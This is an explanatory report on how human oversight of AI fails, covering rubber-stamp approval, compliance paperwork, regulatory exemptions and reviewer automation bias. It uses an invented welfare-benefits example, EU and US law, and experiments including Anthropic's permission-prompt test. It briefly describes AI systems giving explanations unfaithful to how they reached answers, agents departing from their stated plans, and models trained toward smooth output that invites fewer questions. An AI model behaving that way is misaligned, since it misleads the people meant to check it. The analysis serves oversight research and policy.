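# Failure modes of AI oversight: rubber-stamp review, compliance theatre and threshold avoidance

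## What AI oversight consists of and where it can fail

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which people or checking systems examine an AI system or its outputs and can stop or change them. Examples include a welfare officer who confirms a computer's recommendation before the letter goes out, an engineer who watches an automated process and can switch it off, and a regulator who asks a company for its test results. Oversight requires both examination and the power to intervene, so it excludes an examiner who cannot change anything and a manager who can halt a system but never looks at it.

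Oversight sometimes fails because a reviewer examines a case carefully and still gets it wrong. It can also fail because the examination has stopped or never began, even though evidence of it is still being produced. In rubber-stamp review, someone records an approval without having examined the case well enough for a refusal to be likely. Compliance theatre consists of documents, audits or reports that show compliance without changing or testing what the system does. In threshold avoidance, an organisation escapes review altogether by designing, describing or splitting a system so that it stays below the line at which a rule requires review.

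### Five steps, followed through one system

Under most laws and company policies, AI oversight consists of scoping, documentation, review, reporting and enforcement. In an invented example, a software firm sells a regional welfare agency in the EU a model that reads applications for unemployment benefit, estimates whether each applicant qualifies, and recommends "grant" or "refuse" to a caseworker. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the system. The Act's duties for systems like this one do not start until December 2027.

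Scoping means deciding whether a system falls under a rule. The decision is based on a description of the system's purpose and produces a classification, often a risk tier, which is a class of systems that receive a set amount of review according to the harm they could do. This system looks easy to classify, because Annex III of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, includes a nearly identical product and classes it as high-risk even though it only gives a case handler a recommendation.

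However, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for somebody else's assessment. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for this exemption. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies, documents that assessment before the sale and registers the system. Authorities see the reasoning if they ask for it.

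Suppose the firm's sales staff start describing the product as a tool that summarises applications. The Commission's examples exempt a tool that summarises medical reports, partly on the ground that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. So an assumption about careful human review, two steps further on, settles whether the system needs the full set of safeguards in the first place. If caseworkers later read only the summaries, the reason for the exemption has gone, but the classification stands until somebody reopens it. (The examples come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a draft on which it took comments until 23 July 2026.)

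Outsiders cannot tell when a system has been wrongly classified as exempt from the high-risk rules, because it has no high-risk file and neither does a properly exempt system. This problem, known as null compliance, has also arisen under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The EU partly addresses it by requiring providers to register systems they have exempted themselves. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, kept this register but cut two items from what an entry must contain.

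The next step is documentation, which uses test results, descriptions of the data and known limits to produce a technical file, instructions for use and an impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 26*, on deployers' duties, requires the agency to use the provider's information in its own data protection assessment, so a weakness in the provider's file carries over into the agency's. Suppose the firm tested its model on old applications from another region, where seasonal work is rare, and the agency's lawyer copies the accuracy figure. Both files are then complete and signed, and an inspector would have to rerun the test on local applications to find anything wrong.

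In the review step, a reviewer receives a case and a recommendation, then approves, changes or refuses the recommendation. Article 26 requires the agency to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

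A caseworker at the agency sees that the model recommends "refuse" and presses the confirm button. If she had opened the attached bank statement, she would have found that the model had counted a single insurance payment as monthly income. The log records her name, the time and "approved" whether or not she checked the statement before confirming. An outsider would notice that staff nearly always agree with the model, but they would also do so if the model were excellent. The override rate, the share of all cases in which the reviewer departs from the model's recommendation, is therefore not enough on its own to tell whether reviewers are checking cases.

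Reporting turns logs, complaints and error counts into figures for managers and notices to authorities. The agency must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. Those reports and notices depend on someone noticing a problem, so when reporting fails, the results tend to look very good. The caseworker who missed the insurance payment did not log an error because she did not know there was one, and the monthly dashboard therefore shows all cases reviewed by a human, no incidents and a green indicator.

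The last part of oversight is enforcement, in which authorities receive reports and complaints and respond by ordering corrections, imposing fines or closing the file. The wrongly refused applicant complains to an equality body. Under the Omnibus, such a body gets its documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, which can request them from the provider or the agency. The equality body receives the classification memo, the impact assessment, the approval log and the dashboard, all in order. Its investigator also has no agreed standard for judging the review itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for "effective" oversight under Article 14 as an unsolved problem, and tests of compliance as likely to be complex. If the investigator closes the file, the public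 sees an agency with no penalties, as it would if the agency had done everything right.

### Records that outlive the check

Each of the five steps leaves a record, but someone can create the record without doing the check, and this takes far less time. Reading an application with its attachments might take a caseworker fifteen minutes, while confirming it takes a second. An organisation that counts confirmations therefore gives caseworkers a reason to confirm applications without reading them.

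The five steps also depend on each other. The reviewer trusts the technical file, the dashboard counts the reviewer's clicks, and the investigator reads the dashboard. If nobody makes a check at the second step, the remaining three can therefore miss the omission, and each can make it seem more certain that the check was done. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for cases where people turn weakly supported AI outputs into polished documents and the original doubt is lost. The term also fits oversight files. The accuracy figure from the wrong region began as a test result with a caveat and ended up in an official assessment without the caveat.

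### Three forms of human involvement

"Human in the loop" covers at least three jobs, and they fail differently.

A human can approve each decision. In the benefits example, no letter goes out until a caseworker confirms it. This form of oversight can catch a single odd case if she looks at it, but it takes more staff time with every application.

A human can instead monitor and intervene. The model sends its own letters while a supervisor watches the queue and can pause it or reverse a decision. This works when mistakes become visible quickly. If a wrongly refused applicant gives up and borrows money from her sister, the supervisor never sees the mistake.

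A human can instead set limits and review totals. The head of the agency lets the model grant benefits but never refuse them, caps the sums, and compares results across districts once a month. She may find a pattern that no single caseworker could see, but she will not find the insurance payment.

Article 14 does not generally require the first form. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the people in charge must be able to disregard any particular output, but they do not have to approve every one. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. A company policy that promises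 "human oversight" without naming the form therefore commits the company to little.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The oldest of these duties already binds the welfare agency. It comes from Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

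An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person nominally review them. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, ruled out "fabricating human involvement" in its 2017 draft guidance, a position that Privacy International (2017) supported in its comments. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision", as IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* reported. The Working Party adopted the revised text, *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), in February 2018.

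The EU's highest court then changed what counts as an automated decision in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding on a contract (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). By the same reasoning, a benefits score could be an automated decision if caseworkers rely heavily on it, even if they enter the final decision themselves.

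Britain has put a similar idea into law. The amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. In late January 2026, the official text still marked most of these provisions as not yet in force.

Two EU reform packages have similar names and are easily confused. The one on data protection is unfinished. The Commission proposed changing Article 22, but a Council draft appears to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In August 2026 EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reported that Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules remained fully in force.

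The EU's AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, but many guides still give the old date of August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates and the parts of the Act that already apply, including the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models.

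California, New York and Illinois regulate a different group, the developers of the most capable AI models. California's law defines this group partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. None of the three laws applies to the welfare agency. The dates below for all three states come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the trade news site The Paypers. The Illinois dates also draw on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

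| Rule | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III (benefits, hiring, credit) | Human oversight by design and by competent staff | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products under Annex I | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
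| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Law takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already in service on the starting date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. If the invented agency installs its benefits model in November 2027, it could therefore have more than two and a half years longer to comply than if it waits until the new year. It may choose November because it has the budget then, rather than to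 avoid the rules.

### Drift and bad faith

Some failures along the five steps involve deceit, as when a provider knows its tool decides cases but calls it a summariser. The other failures in the benefits example can happen without any deceit. The lawyer copied a figure she believed, the dashboard's designer counted what was easy to count, and the caseworker may have read every attachment for the first month and stopped after several hundred sensible recommendations.

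Kasneci and Kasneci describe this as a failure in which an organisation keeps human oversight in name but loses the ability to scrutinise the machine's recommendations, and workflows make this normal before anyone recognises a hazard. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that people keep the skill to judge a task by doing it. As the AI does the task instead, they lose that skill, until oversight "becomes a signature". Both works reason from how such failures could arise, and Kasneci and Kasneci explicitly give no estimate of how common they are. It is clear enough that drift can produce nearly every failure described here, but much harder to tell how often it does so compared with deceit.

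The two can also mix. In the November column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI had lost the work for letting AI do the grading. The graders presumably knew they were cutting corners, but nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI wanted sham grades, and the company dismissed the people who supplied them.

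The difference affects which remedies would help. The threat of a fine may deter the provider with the misleading sales description, but it does much less to change what the caseworker does, because she thinks she is reviewing. She has the authority and competence to change the decision, as the European guidance calls for, but she has not opened the bank statement.

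## Why reviewers approve without examining

The caseworker in the benefits example may leave the bank statement closed because she has no time to open it. Suppose the model sends 400 recommendations a day to three caseworkers, who each have six hours for reviewing after meetings and phone calls. Together they have 1,080 minutes, or 2.7 minutes per case. Even if practice has cut a real check from fifteen minutes to twelve, they can finish only 90 checks a day. They approve the other 310 cases after a glance or without looking at them at all.

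Caseworkers can't close that gap by being more diligent. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, eight wrong ones arrive each day, and 90 cases picked at random will contain about two of them. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that a review stops, is then 22.5% on average at best, even if caseworkers never misjudge a file they open. They could catch more by choosing the 90 well, but they would need to know where the model tends to go wrong, and they would learn this mostly from errors they had already caught.

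Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put experts in psychology and computer science in roughly this position. The experts received 82 student answers that an AI had graded, and had 20 minutes to look for its mistakes, which is under 15 seconds per answer. They often set about checking every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with narrower approaches, such as looking at borderline grades or at places where the AI was likely to award points too freely. (This is the experts' own account of the task, from workshops on how to design the screens.)

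People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, have even more to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, written reasoning and commands faster than anyone can review them. The supervisor is also usually the user, who wants the task finished.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In some of the experiments below, people could take as long as they liked over each case and still approved a great many bad ones.

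### Rare errors and the reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people search for something that may or may not be there. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Each case gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. That impression is stronger on average for bad cases, but an honest applicant with odd paperwork can look worse than a wrongly assessed one with tidy paperwork. The reviewer stops every case that looks worse than some threshold, so her results depend on how well she can tell bad cases from good ones and on where she sets the threshold.

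*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas for someone who checks AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that a review stops. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a high d′ is good at telling acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, and a reviewer with a high c needs strong evidence before she stops a case.

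The best threshold depends on how common bad cases are. If a share p of all cases is bad, stopping a case pays off on average only when the evidence favours "bad" over "good" by a ratio of more than

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss).

If half of all cases are bad and both kinds of error are equally serious, this ratio is 1, and the reviewer should choose whichever answer looks more likely. If only 2% are bad, the ratio is 49, and she should approve nearly everything. The table applies this to a reviewer who looks at all 400 cases in a day, eight of them bad, and is fairly good at telling good cases from bad ones (d′ = 2).

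| Where the reviewer sets her threshold | Bad cases caught (of 8) | Good cases wrongly stopped (of 392) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if half of all cases were bad | 6.7 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| To make as few mistakes as possible | 1.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| As if a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm | 4.7 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible catches about one bad case in six. If she approves every case without examining it, she is still right 98% of the time, makes less than one extra mistake a day, and saves herself all the work.

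So a reviewer can slide towards approval without being lazy, simply by weighing a miss and a false alarm about equally. Her daily experience encourages this, because a colleague complains about the delay when she wrongly stops a case, but she usually hears nothing when she wrongly passes one, since the applicant is the one harmed. *Measuring the Human Contribution* defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. The opposite fault, reflexive suspicion, is a threshold that is too strict, and a test that counts only the errors a reviewer catches would reward it.

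People behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

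Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can increase misses. When Epping and colleagues used the majority verdict of seven students instead of one student's verdict, the miss rate in the one-in-ten condition went up. If each reviewer is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Majority voting amplifies whatever most reviewers already do, and here most of them missed the cell. A rule that lets any single reviewer stop a case would catch more but also raise more false alarms.

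The threshold does move if reviewers' experience changes. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prize money, Epping and colleagues kept the real stream at one cancerous cell in five and varied only the images on which users got feedback. Users whose feedback images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in the real stream and raised more false alarms. Users also apparently noticed more than they could report with yes-or-no answers. With unbalanced feedback, pooled yes-or-no verdicts missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected these statistically for systematic underestimation, the pooled answers missed about 9%, with roughly 3% false alarms.

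The result matters for any office where nearly all recommendations are sound, because each improvement in the model makes its remaining errors rarer and pushes the reviewer's threshold further towards approval. However, the participants were students and app users rather than caseworkers, and they judged cell images, which have no attachments that a reviewer could skip.

### When the machine answers first

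The students saw only an image, whereas the caseworker sees the word "refuse" on her screen before she has read anything. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias adds to this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work, in which people overlook problems the system failed to flag or follow its wrong advice. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

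According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest experimental estimate of how wrong AI suggestions affect reviewers' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave only partial protection, as very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

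Benefits caseworkers respond in a similar way. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 hard questions each about food assistance rules. Those who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%. Chatbots that were at least 96% accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and even those that were 53% to 73% accurate raised it by 8.

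On average, then, the caseworkers gained from the help, and an agency that tracked only the average would judge the tool a success. But a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut their accuracy by two-thirds, compared with colleagues who saw no suggestion. These were the questions that caseworkers answered best on their own, so people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. They also turned down good advice, reaching only 65% accuracy on hard questions when every suggestion was correct. More suspicion would have fixed the first problem but worsened the second, so their main difficulty seems to have been telling good advice from bad.

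Discrimination is harder to spot than a wrong answer, because each decision can look defensible. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people from an online panel to pick three of five job candidates within four minutes. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group. Participants favoured the two groups about equally when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. For high-status jobs, when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates or only candidates from the other group, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time.

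When the AI's bias was milder and more realistic, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' selection rates and the AI's. Experience of hiring did not protect people from the AI's influence, and participants who rated its advice as poor still shifted towards it in some conditions. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

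The participants may have acted reasonably. The candidates were equally good, so using the AI's suggestion as a tie-breaker did the employer no harm, and no single shortlist contained a mistake. The experiment is therefore little guide to how often people miss a plain error. It does show that a reviewer who judges one shortlist at a time can pass on a bias visible only in the totals.

Professionals did no better in a larger experiment for the European Commission, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research unit.

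Some reviewers resist bad advice. In the best counterexample, a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. They relied little on the AI overall and a good deal on their own judgment. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot with mostly nurses, contrasts this with its own result, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The gap may exist because the dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, while the nurses judged short written cases, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

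The nurses' behaviour also suggests that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate steps. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts flagged 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. By the formulas above, that gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts could tell wrong ratings from correct ones moderately well but leaned towards agreeing with the AI. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Yet they changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, against 17% of the cases where the AI was right, so the changes alone would barely show that they had noticed the errors.

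### Does it help to judge first?

If the trouble is that the machine's answer comes first, reviewers could commit to their own answer before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, and it also leaves a record for later analysis. A trial in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* tested the idea directly. In November 2026 Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, reported on 48 physicians who listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. (The 48 included 18 medical students in their final year.)

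The researchers told all the physicians that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. They then made it less accurate with each block of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the physicians saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others listened and gave a verdict and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and could then revise their own. All of them could replay a recording as often as they wanted. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal, so the rarity of abnormal recordings cannot explain the results.

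Accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. With two possible answers and an AI that was always wrong, a score of 58.3% means the physicians went along with the AI in about 42% of the final cases. In the last block, physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and no evidence that it helps.

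The physicians' unassisted answers did not become less accurate across the four blocks, and in the last three they were more accurate than the answers physicians gave after seeing the AI's. The physicians who judged first therefore had better answers on record and then replaced some of them with worse ones. Although the trial did not test this, a hospital could keep the first answers and send every disagreement to a second doctor, which would use the early judgement without relying on the same person to defend it.

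The physicians gave way because they became less confident in their own first verdicts, although those verdicts had not become less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did.

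The set-up was artificial in ways that matter. The AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, always played in the same order, and in the last block the picture of the heartbeat did not match the sound, so the effects of the AI's errors and the mismatch are hard to separate. The physicians had no patient in front of them and no other tests to consult. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had found that forcing people to think before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. This may still work for other tasks, and Schlicker and colleagues add that it might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. A company that already relies on it as a safeguard should test it on its own reviewers.

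### Fifty harmless prompts and a dangerous one

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. The largest measurement of it comes from a vendor's announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. In "auto mode", a separate automated classifier decides which actions to block.

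Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded test, a known bad case placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

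The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
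|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which is evidence against the common defence of human review that people will catch whatever the machine misses. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of these commands too, or about 16. People and classifier tended to overlook the same commands, and using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, a single hard-to-spot command could account for most of the 116.

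Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had only just started. The rarity of dangerous commands may again play a part in the decline, alongside tiredness, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

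Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They are evidently willing to refuse when judging whether the agent is about to do what they want. Plans are easier to judge than single commands and come up less often. Some of the rejections surely reflect taste or a change of mind rather than danger. Relying on plans is also risky because an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

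Many users have switched the permission questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the user no longer acts as a reviewer in those sessions.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and reported it in an article explaining why it was making auto mode the default. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. Developers with their own files at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

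A bigger gap is that Anthropic does not publish the share of harmless commands that each reviewer wrongly stopped in the same sessions. The two can't be compared properly without it, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which real users refuse any prompt, their d′ would be roughly 0.8, which is poor. The experiment doesn't provide even a rough figure of this kind for the classifier.

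The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and considers auto mode better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A missed dangerous action would do the most harm in those cases, and the company's own data give little reason to expect that a tired reviewer would catch it.

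### The skill that review depends on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice they need to do it. Because the machine handles the routine cases, operators lose skill over months and years and also lose track of what is going on. They have to step in only when the machine fails, which is when the situation is most unusual and they are least prepared.

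Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Besides the loss of practice described in the World Economic Forum piece, they point out that a person who only approves results has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another explanation. A reviewer also learns little about recognizing bad results from approving thousands of good ones.

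Better AI may lead reviewers to stop examining its output sooner. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a 2026 study of recruiting, describes earlier research on what it calls "falling asleep at the wheel". In that research, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues. This looks more like reduced effort than lost skill, since skill does not vanish during an experiment. In daily work, reduced effort would probably lead to lost skill, because people who stop trying also stop practising.

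There is less direct evidence of lost skill than of anchoring or the effect of rarity. Most of the experiments above took one or two sittings, which is too short for skills to decline. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of growing distant from the code they review, and on early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk of deskilling among endoscopists after exposure to AI. None of this evidence shows how quickly a benefits caseworker would lose her judgement, or whether a few unassisted cases a week would preserve it.

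Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long task. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and people have had only a few years with these tools. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help. But users rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or can further anchor the user's judgement.

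Better training may not make vigilant human review unnecessary, and could make the problem worse, because developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour output that reads smoothly and invites fewer questions. The reviewers' weakness would then become part of the system they are supposed to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility rather than an observed fact.

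Staff turnover is the more ordinary danger for the welfare agency. Caseworkers who assessed applications before the agency adopted the model can at least remember what a suspicious bank statement looks like. A colleague who joins two years later may never have decided a case without a recommendation already on the screen, and has no earlier skill to fall back on.

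## Reviewers without time, information or authority

A caseworker who has kept all her skills still can't stop a wrong refusal if the agency gives her no time to read the file or marks her down for disagreeing with the model. Her managers decide how much time she gets and how she is assessed, mostly before she sees her first case.

### Four conditions for a review that can change an outcome

A reviewer needs time, information from a source other than the machine, competence, and the authority to refuse without being penalised. Kasneci and Kasneci give nearly the same list in their account of "fictional human oversight".

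Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. Suppose the caseworker has a whole day for one application, twenty years of experience and a manager who welcomes disagreement, but her screen shows only the model's summary, which lists the one-off insurance payment as monthly income. She will approve the mistaken refusal even if she reviews it carefully.

How much time reviewers have for each case depends on staffing. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, so that an organisation has to set aside the time before it promises the review. The AI Act's rule for deployers does not mention time, so an agency that allows 2.7 minutes per case could argue that it meets the wording, unless a regulator interprets the required "support" as including time.

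Independent information comes from outside the AI system, such as the bank statement itself or a phone call to the applicant. The system's explanation of its own output does not qualify. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites research in which language models gave fluent reasons that did not reflect what had produced their answers. A police officer who reads a model's risk summary and then its justification therefore still has no independent check on the summary.

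A competent reviewer knows how often the tool is wrong. London police officers who reviewed live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were, according to research summarised in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). The officers were free to reject any match, so more authority would not have helped.

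Reviewers can have formal authority that is hard to use. If approving takes one click while refusing takes a written justification and a talk with a supervisor, a caseworker with a queue will come to prefer approving. Targets can push reviewers toward approval even more strongly, and two American lawsuits center on how much discretion insurers left their reviewers.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

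Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) for more than a decade. The process relies on a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, the system flags claims that do not match the list, and doctors employed by Cigna as medical directors then sign the denials in batches.

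Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents seen by the reporters. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each of hers would have taken about 30 full-time doctors over the same period.

Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not see patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the flagged claims lacked information as basic as the patient's gender. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The reviewers were competent physicians, but on this account they lacked the information they needed to use their expertise.

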